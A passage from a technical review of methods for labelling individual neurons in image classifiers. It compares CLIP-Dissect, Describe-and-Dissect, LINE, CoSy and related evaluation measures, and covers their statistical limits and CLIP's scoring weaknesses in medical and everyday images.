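Generating images makes labelling much slower than it is with CLIP-Dissect, which labels five layers in minutes. Describe-and-Dissect takes about 39 seconds per neuron on an older graphics processor, or 22 hours for the 2,048 neurons of ResNet-50's penultimate layer. LINE takes nearly nine minutes per neuron on a much faster processor, so the same layer would take about 12 days. Image generation accounts for 88% of LINE's time. An analyst could save time by labelling only the neurons that matter for a particular prediction.

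Captions introduce errors because a captioning model describes what is in a picture rather than what the neuron responds to. One ResNet-50 neuron seemed to detect animal ears, but Describe-and-Dissect missed the ears and described the animals as resting. Converting images to text can also lose purely visual properties such as contrast.

Cropping should help by removing the rest of the scene, and Bai and colleagues show examples where it did. Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that crops are often unrecognisable and lead to vague labels such as "various perched creatures". Neither group measured the effect of cropping while keeping everything else the same.

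A label can also describe images that the network would never be given in use. Bai and colleagues labelled the neurons of a satellite image classifier with a probing set that included ordinary photographs, and 42% of the neurons in its last block got labels about fishing. Removing these neurons did not change the accuracy for any of the ten classes, so they conclude that the neurons are irrelevant to the task. The neurons probably do not respond to satellite images at all, in which case "fishing" describes only the photographs that activated them.

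Generated images can make a wrong label pass or a correct one fail. A correct label may fail if the generator can't draw the concept, which is more likely for medical or satellite images. When Ji and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the generated pictures looked quite unlike real aerial views, and SIEVE's average activation rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for the network trained on Places365.

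A wrong label can also pass because something else in the generated pictures activates the neuron. If a neuron responds to curly coats, images of "poodle" will activate it reliably, even though the label is too narrow. Selecting labels by highest mean activation, as LINE does, encourages this kind of error. Bai and colleagues defend using unusual images by arguing that a neuron labelled "car" should respond to all kinds of cars. This is a fair requirement, but meeting it doesn't show that the neuron responds only to cars.

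Removing the labelled object from a natural photograph tests the label more directly. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this with an image-editing model, and two neurons' activations fell almost to zero when a volcano or a steam train disappeared. In other cases, the editing model left the object in place or changed unrelated parts of the photograph, so a person still had to inspect the results.

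## How neuron labels are tested

Human raters preferred Describe-and-Dissect's labels to CLIP-Dissect's, but CLIP-Dissect did better in LINE's test with generated images. Both results can hold because the two tests detect different errors. Raters who see only a neuron's top images can't tell when a label is too general, and the test with generated images misses labels that are too narrow.

### Class names and top images

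Each neuron in the final layer has a known correct label, the name of its class, because training raises the neuron's value for that class and lowers it for all others. Comparing a method's labels with the class names needs no human raters and shows whether the method can find the right word when there is one. A hidden neuron often has no such word, because it may respond to several unrelated things or to a pattern without a name. Oikarinen and colleagues raise a similar objection to MILAN's test, which compares labels with human descriptions and so assumes that each neuron has one correct description.

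Wrong answers are also unusually easy to reject when the word list contains only class names. ImageNet's classes hardly overlap and are equally common, so the list includes "goldfish" and "tench" but not "fish" or "animal". A method that tends to choose overly general labels can't choose them from this list.

Human ratings of a neuron's top-activating images work for any layer and take little work, because about ten images per neuron are enough. But raters never see images that contain the labelled concept and don't activate the neuron. If the top images all show dogs, the label "animal" fits all of them, even if the neuron doesn't respond to cats, birds or fish.

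### Generated images and CoSy

*CoSy* starts from the label instead of the neuron's top images. Its test has three steps:

1. A text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, generates a set of images $G$ from the label.
2. The network processes these images and a control set $X_0$ of natural images, usually the validation images of the dataset on which it was trained.
3. Two scores measure how much more strongly the neuron responds to the generated images.

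The scores are

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{|X_0|\,|G|}\sum_{x\in X_0}\sum_{g\in G}\mathbf 1\{a_k(x)<a_k(g)\},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar a_k(G)-\bar a_k(X_0)}{\sigma_k(X_0)}.$$

The AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image does, and it is also the main measure in LINE's evaluation. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the difference between the neuron's average activations on generated and control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. If a neuron averages 1.6 on generated fins and 0.4 on control images, and the control activations have a standard deviation of 0.3, its MAD is 4.

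The test only works if the network treats generated images much like real ones. For 50 ImageNet classes and four networks, each class's output neuron responded slightly more to generated images than to natural ones, but the two sets of activations overlapped widely. Correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random class names 0.44 to 0.49. The test can therefore separate a correct label from an unrelated one, but this experiment did not include near misses, such as "goldfish" for a neuron that responds to all fish.

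*CoSy* then compared labelling methods on 50 neurons from a late hidden layer of each of six networks. The average AUCs were:

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO transformer, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
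| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which gives it an advantage on that metric. On MAD, CLIP-Dissect scored highest on all four convolutional networks. MILAN scored close to chance, partly because labels such as "white areas" and "nothing" are hard for the image generator to depict. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the generator failed.

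The same ambiguity affects comparisons between layers. In ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in the earlier layers, whereas human evaluators had found that CLIP-Dissect's labels fitted best in the first layer of ResNet-50. Both the networks and the tests differ here. The word "green" can fit ten green pictures perfectly, but an image generator given that word must also choose a subject to depict.

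### Comparing activations with concept presence

Oikarinen and colleagues put the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into one framework, NeuronEval, which represents each test as a comparison of two vectors with one entry per image. The activation vector $q_k$ contains the neuron's activations. The concept vector $c_t$ contains the probability that each image shows the concept $t$, according to dataset labels, human raters, a vision-language model or the prompts used to generate images.

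Some measures first turn both vectors into yes-or-no values. The neuron counts as active on a chosen top fraction of the images, and the concept counts as present when its probability is at least 0.5. If $A$ is the set of images that activate the neuron and $C$ is the set that contain the concept, then

$$\mathrm{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad \mathrm{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}.$$

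If a label is treated as a prediction of when the neuron is active, recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. Raters who look at a neuron's top images are estimating recall. Studies that instead treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two names.

Correlation uses the full range of values in both vectors:

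$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(q_{ki}-\mu_q)(c_{ti}-\mu_c)}{\sigma_q\,\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each vector's mean and standard deviation. It is high when the neuron's activation is above average on images with the concept and below average on the others.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with a neuron that responds only to pets. Of the six probing images, the neuron is active on the first three (a dog, a cat and another dog) and inactive on the last three (a bear, a monkey and a flamingo).

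| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Dog" covers two of the three activating images, so its recall is 2/3, and both dog images activate the neuron, so its precision is 1. "Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision. Of these three scores, only intersection over union is highest for "pet" alone. Correlation is also highest for "pet", at 1, compared with 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal" because every image contains an animal, so the concept vector never varies.

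F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so it ranks labels in the same order as intersection over union (IoU). AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for the concept's presence changes.

### Removing and adding labels

Two checks extend the pet example to any measure. The missing-labels check randomly deletes half of a correct concept's positive labels, which simulates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels check adds positive labels to random images until the concept has twice as many, which simulates a label that is too general. Both changes make the label worse, so its score should fall.

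A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in more than 90% of cases on both checks. Oikarinen and colleagues applied the checks to real units from vision and language models and to simulated neurons that match a concept exactly. For the simulated neurons, the average score changes depended on how common the concept was:

| Measure | Missing labels, concept in 10% of images | Missing labels, 0.1% | Extra labels, 10% | Extra labels, 0.1% |
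|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Standard AUC | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.084 | −0.0008 |
| CoSy's AUC | −0.026 | −0.0003 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mean activation difference | −0.035 | −0.0003 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Intersection over union | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| F1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| AUPRC | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
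| Correlation | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Cosine | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Of the 18 measures, only the last five in the table passed. The two versions of AUC fail different checks because the standard version measures how well the concept predicts whether the neuron is active, while CoSy's version measures how well the activation predicts the concept.

Rare concepts cause most of the failures, and each ImageNet class appears in only 0.1% of the images. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 images show fish and that a neuron has the value 1 on those images and 0 on the rest. The label "goldfish" covers only 25 of the 50. With ties counted as half, CoSy's type of AUC for this label is

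$$\frac{49{,}950+0.5\times25}{49{,}975}=0.99975.$$

The label misses half of what the neuron responds to, but the other 25 fish images are too few among nearly 50,000 negatives to affect the score or change the mean activation difference much.

Real hidden neurons gave similar results. In the last block of ResNet-50, deleting half the labels noticeably lowered CoSy's version of AUC for 47% of the neurons and the mean activation difference for 46%, although it should have lowered both for nearly all of them. The same deletion lowered correlation and intersection over union for every neuron. Adding labels lowered the standard AUC for 49% of the neurons and recall for none. The main failures remained when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced these artificial random changes with real narrower and broader classes from WordNet.

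Another of their experiments confirms that the class-name test is easy. They used several measures to score every pairing of a vision transformer's 1,000 final-layer neurons with the 1,000 class names, then checked how well each measure separated right pairs from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Recall and mean activation difference both reached 0.999. After they added 400 broader classes, both as neurons and as labels, recall fell to 0.08 and mean activation difference to 0.19, while correlation fell only to 0.94. A measure can do almost perfectly on class names and still fail to rule out labels that are too broad or too narrow.

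A measure can pass both checks and still be unreliable in some respects. Adding 1 to all activations of a set of neurons with known concepts cut cosine's score on this kind of test from about 0.9 to below 0.05 but did not change the other measures' scores. The next layer can cancel such a constant, so the constant gives no information about what a neuron detects. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the mean.

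### How to read CoSy scores

A high CoSy score shows that images generated from the label activate the neuron, but not that the label covers everything that activates it. Generated images of dogs would activate the pet neuron as reliably as generated images of pets, so "dog" and "pet" would score about the same. CoSy's two measures pass the extra-labels check, however, so they can detect a label that is too general.

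Replacing these measures with correlation would create another problem. In a test with generated images, the concept vector marks only those images as positive, so control images that happen to show the concept count as negative. If there are 50 generated images of goldfish and the control set contains 50 real ones, half of the positive labels are missing. A measure that passes the missing-labels check would then penalise the correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a model estimate the concept's presence in every image, or combining precision from generated images with recall from human ratings of top images, so that each detects the error the other misses.

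This limits what later papers can conclude from CoSy scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluate LINE with CoSy's AUC and mean activation difference. LINE's high AUCs are good evidence that its labels name something the neurons respond to, but weak evidence that the labels are broad enough. Its low correlations on natural images are more informative about breadth. SIEVE's activation rate has the same limitation as CoSy's scores, because it is precision measured on generated images.

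### Human ratings beyond the top images

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, used human ratings to estimate correlation, which requires knowing whether each image in the probing set contains the concept. Paying three raters to check all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600 for a single label. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1% of the images, a sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it.

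Mixing top images with random ones doesn't solve this by itself. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlation from 25 top images and 25 random ones in the earlier work, it failed the extra-labels check, because the top images dominated the sample. *Beyond Top Activations* also favours informative images but corrects for having chosen them more often. The ideal probability of choosing image $x_i$ is proportional to

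$$\lvert\bar q_{ki}\,\bar c_{ti}\rvert,$$

where the bars mean that each vector has had its mean subtracted and been divided by its standard deviation. Images that contribute most to the correlation then appear most often. The true concept values are unknown before the study, so SigLIP estimates them. The sampling distribution is

$$q(x)=0.8\,q_{\mathrm{SigLIP}}(x)+0.2\,p(x),$$

where $p$ gives every image the same chance. Each sampled image receives the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, so an image that is ten times as likely to appear counts a tenth as much. The uniform part keeps every image in play, including those with low activations, and prevents any weight from exceeding 5. This sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

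Raters' mistakes are a second problem. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, raters gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. A rater with that error rate who checked 50,000 images, 50 of which contained the concept, would correctly detect it in about 38 images and wrongly report it in about 11,500. The error rate is also uncertain. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated it at 13% from five neurons, while the later version's 23% came from ten.

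The study therefore combines ratings with Bayes' rule. If $r$ of $m$ raters report the concept, each with error rate $\eta$, and the prior probability of its presence is $\beta$, the estimated probability is

$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^r\eta^{m-r}}{\beta(1-\eta)^r\eta^{m-r}+(1-\beta)\,\eta^r(1-\eta)^{m-r}}.$$

With three raters and an error rate of 23%, this gives:

| Raters who report the concept | Majority vote | Bayes, prior of 5% | Bayes, prior of 50% |
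|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

For a rare concept, two positive ratings out of three are more likely to be mistakes than a real detection, but a majority vote counts them as a certain detection. Combining the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. This prior can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of evaluating 1,000 labels from $90,000 to $2,160, with 180 images per label and three raters per image.

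### Which methods did best

The study began with an automated comparison in which SigLIP supplied the concept values, and then chose five methods for human evaluation. One was MAIA, a language model agent that investigates a neuron by generating and editing images. Another was Linear Explanations, restricted here to one concept per neuron. Raters evaluated the labels of 100 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer. The average correlations were:

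| Method | ResNet-50, same prior for all images | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, same prior for all images | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

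Linear Explanations came first in every column, probably because it is the only one of the five methods that fits its label to the full range of activations. This version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so a SigLIP prior may favour it. With the same prior for all images, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network ($p=0.06$ and $p=0.43$), though its leads over the other three methods were significant.

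The automated comparison included a version of Linear Explanations that uses dataset labels instead of SigLIP. On ResNet-50 it scored 0.179, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 0.190, but on the transformer it scored 0.270 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.185. Fitting the whole activation range therefore seems to help on the transformer even without SigLIP, but the evidence on ResNet-50 is weaker.

Describe-and-Dissect's results show how much the choice of images shown to raters matters. Raters who saw only top images clearly preferred its labels to CLIP-Dissect's. When raters saw images from across the activation range, and all images had the same prior, the two methods were almost equal on ResNet-50. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the weak results of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA to overly specific labels and uneven quality. It also ran Describe-and-Dissect with a different language model, Llama 3.1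 8B, so the two comparisons did not test exactly the same version of the method.

For most methods, the study used ImageNet validation images both to create the labels and to test them, although Oikarinen and colleagues had advised using separate images for the two steps. Reusing the images could favour methods that fit their labels to many images. The effect is probably small when a method uses tens of thousands of images to choose one concept.

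The best average correlations were only about 0.2, which means that the concept's presence accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation ($0.2^2=0.04$). Rater errors may lower the scores, but many neurons also respond to more than one thing. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single specific concept can describe it well. Some transformer neurons had correlations above 0.5, including one that responds to Alpine ibexes and mountain goats. In the automated comparison, Linear Explanations scored higher when it could combine several concepts. Its score rose from 0.24 to 0.38 on ResNet-50, where it used an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron, and from 0.30 to 0.35 on the transformer, where it used an average of 1.8.

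## How labels change with the images, the word list and the scoring model

Labelling a neuron requires three inputs from outside the network: the probing images, the word list, and the model that scores how well each word fits an image. Changing any of these can change the neuron's label.

### How far a sample of images can mislead

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng treat neuron labelling as the reverse of training a classifier, because it searches for a label that matches a given neuron rather than a network that matches given labels. Both rely on a sample of images, so a poor label or network can score well by chance. Learning theory provides limits on how much chance can inflate a classifier's score, and Yan and colleagues adapt those limits to neuron labelling.

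Their theorem concerns the gap between a concept's measured similarity to a neuron and its true similarity, which is the value over all images of the same kind. Suppose the concept set $C$ has $|C|$ concepts and the probing set has $n$ images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is no larger than $r$ for any concept in the set. For accuracy and AUROC,

$$r_{\mathrm{acc}}=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad r_{\mathrm{AUROC}}=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n\,\rho(1-\rho)}}.$$

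Accuracy is the share of images where the neuron is active and the concept is present, or the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. AUROC, like CoSy's AUC, compares the neuron's activations on images with and without the concept. The symbol $\rho$ denotes the share of images with the concept.

With 20,000 concepts, 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the logarithm is $\log(800{,}000)\approx13.6$. Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.012 for accuracy. If the concept appears in one image in a thousand, AUROC's limit is about 32 times as large, or 0.37. The formulas differ only in how many images effectively count:

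| Measure, for a concept in 0.1% of images | Images that count | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.012 |
| Intersection over union, if the neuron is active on 5% of images | about 2,500 | 0.052 |
| Share of images with the concept that activate the neuron | 50 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | about 50 | 0.37 |

The sample may overstate the chosen label's score by $r$ and understate the best label's score by $r$, so the chosen label's true score can be up to $2r$ below the best. For AUROC, $2r$ is 0.74, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful, since chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Lowering $r$ to 0.05 would take about 2.7 million images. Shortening the word list helps much less, because its length appears only inside the logarithm. Cutting the list from 20,000 words to 1,000 lowers the limit for accuracy only from 0.0117 to 0.0103.

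Even the small error limit for accuracy can be too large to distinguish a correct label from a wrong one. Suppose a neuron is active only on goldfish, which appear in 0.1% of the images. "Goldfish" has an accuracy of 1, but "teapot", if equally rare, has 0.998, because the neuron is inactive and teapots are absent in nearly every image. The difference of 0.002 is far smaller than the possible error.

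Actual errors can be smaller than these upper limits. When Yan and colleagues tested the final layer of ResNet-50 with its own class names, AUROC performed much better than on simulated data, probably because those neurons separate their classes well.

The theorem assumes a finite concept set and probing images drawn independently from the population of interest. It does not cover switching to a different kind of image, which can matter far more than sampling error. For example, CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on the final layer of ResNet-50 fell by more than half when CIFAR-100 images replaced the ImageNet validation images.

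The theorem also assumes that we know whether each image contains the concept. If CLIP supplies those values, the guarantee concerns agreement with CLIP. If CLIP scores "fin" highly for every picture of a lake, a larger probing set would make the result more precise without correcting the mistake. Yan and colleagues also have no formula for WPMI, the measure behind CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI, although in their simulations its error shrank at roughly the same rate as for the other measures, halving when the number of images quadrupled.

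### Labelling a neuron a hundred times

Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure how much a label depends on the sample of images. They draw 100 new probing sets from the original one, each of the same size. They draw with replacement, so some images appear several times in a set and about 37% do not appear at all. They label the neuron once with each set, then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If a neuron gets "fin" 70 times, "fish" 20 times, "tail" 7 times and "scales" 3 times, the resulting set is "fin", "fish" and "tail".

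A second theorem gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right label. It requires the right label to be on the word list and its true similarity to exceed every other label's by a fixed margin. In the example above, limiting a single run's chance of error to at most 5% would require a margin of 0.023 for accuracy or 0.74 for AUROC. Near-synonyms such as "fish" and "fishes" would rarely differ that much. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same original images, so any quirks in those images can affect every run.

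The method is still useful as a description of how much labels vary. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect was less stable than Network Dissection, and its labels were more abstract. Network Dissection could not have produced "fostering" or "bibliographic", because Broden's concepts are things that people can mark in a picture. Yan and colleagues also compared the two methods on a vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network:

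| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the most frequent label, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Runs with the most frequent label, Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable than CLIP-Dissect because it uses the position of the activation. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Network Dissection was the less stable method on ConvNeXt. CLIP-Dissect's weighting may also contribute to the difference, because with a long word list the label depends heavily on the top image, and more than a third of the resamples leave that image out.

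A stable label can still be wrong, since a method that labelled every neuron "object" would be perfectly stable. Instability is more informative, because if six labels are needed to cover 90% of a neuron's runs, an explanation should not give only one of them.

The check takes little time, because the network and CLIP process each image only once. With Broden's 1,198 concepts, 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect added about 30% to the computing time. With 20,000 words, the runs took 349 seconds, compared with 278 seconds for computing the activations.

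Labels also change with the size of the probing set. Depending on whether it used 100 ImageNet images, 50,000 or a number in between, CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", and another "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles". Yan and colleagues judge that the labels became more accurate with more images, but they base this on a few examples.

### Medical words for a medical network

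Kim and colleagues, whose method MAMMI adapts the sample size to each neuron, also tested three word lists on their chest X-ray classifier. Two were general lists, and they compiled the third by extracting the nouns from radiology reports. They compared the labels of the final-layer neurons with the names of the diseases:

| Word list | Words | Similarity, CLIP | Similarity, sentence encoder | Hit rate |
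|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.775 | 0.105 | 0 |
| WordNet nouns | 80,000 | 0.725 | 0.154 | 0 |
| Nouns from radiology reports | 1,361 | 0.860 | 0.529 | 0.286 |

The classifier distinguishes 14 diseases, so a hit rate of 0.286 means that four of the 14 neurons got the right name. The reported F1 score of 0.262 would result if three of those four had only the right label and the fourth had one extra label. The radiology list is clearly better, but the other ten neurons still got no correct name.

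Missing words probably don't explain every failure of the general lists, since WordNet includes "pneumonia" and "hernia". A longer list also gives wrong words more chances to score highly by accident. If the scores of irrelevant words follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,361 scores would typically be about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 80,000 about 4.3. A correct word that scores 4 standard deviations above the mean would therefore usually rank first on the short list but not on the long one.

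Both kinds of failure are hard to notice, because the method returns a label either way. MAMMI uses WWW's cutoff, which keeps every word that scores above 95% of the best score. Suppose a fin neuron's images have a similarity of 0.30 to "fin", 0.24 to "boat" and 0.22 to the empty template. If "fin" is on the list, it scores 0.08 (0.30 minus 0.22) and "boat" fails the cutoff. If "fin" and all similar words are missing, "boat" has the best score, 0.02, and passes because the cutoff drops to 0.019. A fixed minimum score, as in CLIP-Dissect, could reject "boat".

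### Scoring models trained on medical images

Kim and colleagues also compared three vision-language models trained on chest X-rays, using the nouns from radiology reports with all three. The average similarity between labels and disease names, measured with the sentence encoder, was 0.529 ± 0.084 for MedCLIP, 0.372 ± 0.070 for CXR-RePaIR and 0.178 ± 0.022 for MedKLIP. MedKLIP's average is barely above the 0.154 that MedCLIP reached with WordNet's nouns, so a scoring model trained on chest X-rays can still give poor labels for them. MedCLIP's lead over CXR-RePaIR is less certain, because each average covers only 14 neurons.

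In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to mammography. Their list had 763 concepts, 369 from mammography and the rest everyday words. They labelled two image encoders with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other trained further on mammograms and their reports. With mammograms as probing images, neurons in the mammography-trained encoder matched more distinct clinical concepts than those in the ImageNet-trained encoder. Labels in the ImageNet-trained encoder's last layer included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet".

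This comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the network, because changing the network also changed the scoring model. Each image encoder was half of the model that scored its labels. For the general version, Salahuddin and colleagues paired the ImageNet-trained encoder with a text encoder trained on biomedical writing, and they do not report training the two together. Without joint training, the similarity between an image vector and a word vector is largely arbitrary.

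In an appendix, Salahuddin and colleagues used ordinary CLIP to score the labels of both networks, with 5,000 ImageNet photographs of dogs and other everyday subjects as probing images. The result reversed, with the ImageNet-trained network now matching more clinical and more everyday concepts, even though the photographs contained no mammograms. Salahuddin and colleagues emphasise the role of the scoring model, but the probing images had also changed. A clearer test would keep the network and images fixed and change only the scoring model.

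Some of the medical labels seem to follow a single keyword. The five best labels for neuron 242 all contained "calcification", and all five of its top images showed calcifications. A radiologist confirmed three of the labels. Of the other two, "secretory calcification" did not appear in the images, and "stable calcification" requires comparing images taken at different times.

Four of the five best labels for another neuron mentioned implants, including "peri-implant fluid", which a mammogram cannot show. Four of that neuron's five top images contained implants, but so did half of the 84 probing images. A neuron unrelated to implants would have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time.

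### Scoring a concept that is not visible

CLIP has a related weakness with ordinary photographs. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied classifiers that first score an image for a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. They tested whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being visible. For each concept, such as an animal's tail, they compared images of a class where it is visible, images of the same class where it is not, and images of a class that never has it. The datasets covered monuments (MonumAI), birds (CUB) and ImageNet objects. The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100:

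| Dataset | Concept visible | Same class, not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept had the higher average score, so 0.50 is chance. The object's class changed the score by 1.4 to 4.4 points, while whether the concept was visible changed it by less than 0.2. The images may be part of the problem, since those without the concept included more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. Even so, a scoring model that behaves like this can hardly distinguish a neuron that responds to fins from one that responds to fish, because it gives "fin" almost the same score whether or not a fish's fins are visible.

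Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a correction called CHILI. In a vision transformer, CLIP's image vector is approximately a sum of contributions from attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from the image patches. The similarity to a text is then also a sum, with one term $A_{lhi}$ for each layer $l$, head $h$ and patch $i$. CHILI smooths each head's map to remove isolated extreme values, which gives $\tilde A_{lhi}$. It then compares the maps with human-drawn masks of the concepts and gives each head the weight

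$$w_{lh}=\mathbb E\bigl[1-e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\bigr],$$

where IoU is the overlap between the head's active region and the mask, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight rises. The sum of $w_{lh}\tilde A_{lhi}$ is the object score, and the remainder, with weights $1-w_{lh}$, is the context score.

Suppose that two heads contribute to the score for "fin" on the angler's photograph. One responds to the fin, overlaps the masks by 0.5 and adds 0.04 to the score. The other responds to the water, overlaps the masks by 0.05 and adds 0.06. With $\alpha=2$, their weights are 0.63 and 0.10. On a picture of an empty lake, only the second head contributes, so the uncorrected score falls from 0.10 to 0.06, a drop of 40%. The object score falls from about 0.031 to 0.006, a drop of about 80%.

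The measured improvement was much smaller. AUROC for telling apart images of the same class with and without the concept rose from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. All three results are still close to the chance level of 0.5.

CHILI also located concepts slightly better. On ImageNet, the average overlap between its maps and the true regions rose from 57.1% to 60.2% for whole objects and from 46.2% to 47.7% for parts. Dropping the context and using only the object score lowered the classifiers' accuracy by just 0.15 to 0.75 percentage points.

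CHILI needs masks to set its weights, which is a drawback for neuron labelling because avoiding masks was one of the main reasons for using CLIP. Kazmierczak and colleagues did not apply CHILI to neuron labelling, so its effect on neuron labels is unknown.

### Objects and their usual backgrounds

A fish and a lake often appear together in captioned photographs, and CLIP's training does not separate them. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) attributes this to the training objective, which raises the similarity between a scene's visual features and an object's name more strongly when the object and scene occur together more often. The benchmark *ORIC* (2025) uses this bias to make harder questions for other vision-language models by choosing absent objects with high CLIP scores.

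Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, measured how often the background causes errors in 18 CLIP and SigLIP models. They grouped similar patches of an image, hid one group at a time from the model, and recorded how much the similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted a prediction as background-driven if the most important regions overlapped mainly with the background.

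They then used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 kinds of background. The accuracy of one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on the edited images than on the originals. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. Some of the drop may be due to flaws introduced by the editing rather than to the unfamiliar backgrounds.

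Across the 18 models, the background caused between 14% and 36% of the errors on these images. When the objects were also smaller, the range was 28% to 51%. Larger models were not reliably better. The largest model trained on the LAION-2B collection was more accurate than the smaller ones, but the background still caused 33% of its errors on images with smaller objects.

These results suggest that "lake" and "fish" are easiest to confuse when the fish takes up little of the picture, as in the angler's photograph. Cropping to the neuron's active region should therefore help. However, most models more often confused similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and another ape, except when the objects were small. Cropping does not prevent this error, which would name a neuron after the wrong species.

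### Word order in longer labels

The meaning of a longer label depends on which words belong together. "A white dog with a red collar" and "a red dog with a white collar" contain the same words but describe different animals. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on images of two objects, pairing each image with a correct caption and a caption with the attributes swapped. CLIP gave the correct caption the higher score 50% to 56% of the time on three synthetic datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

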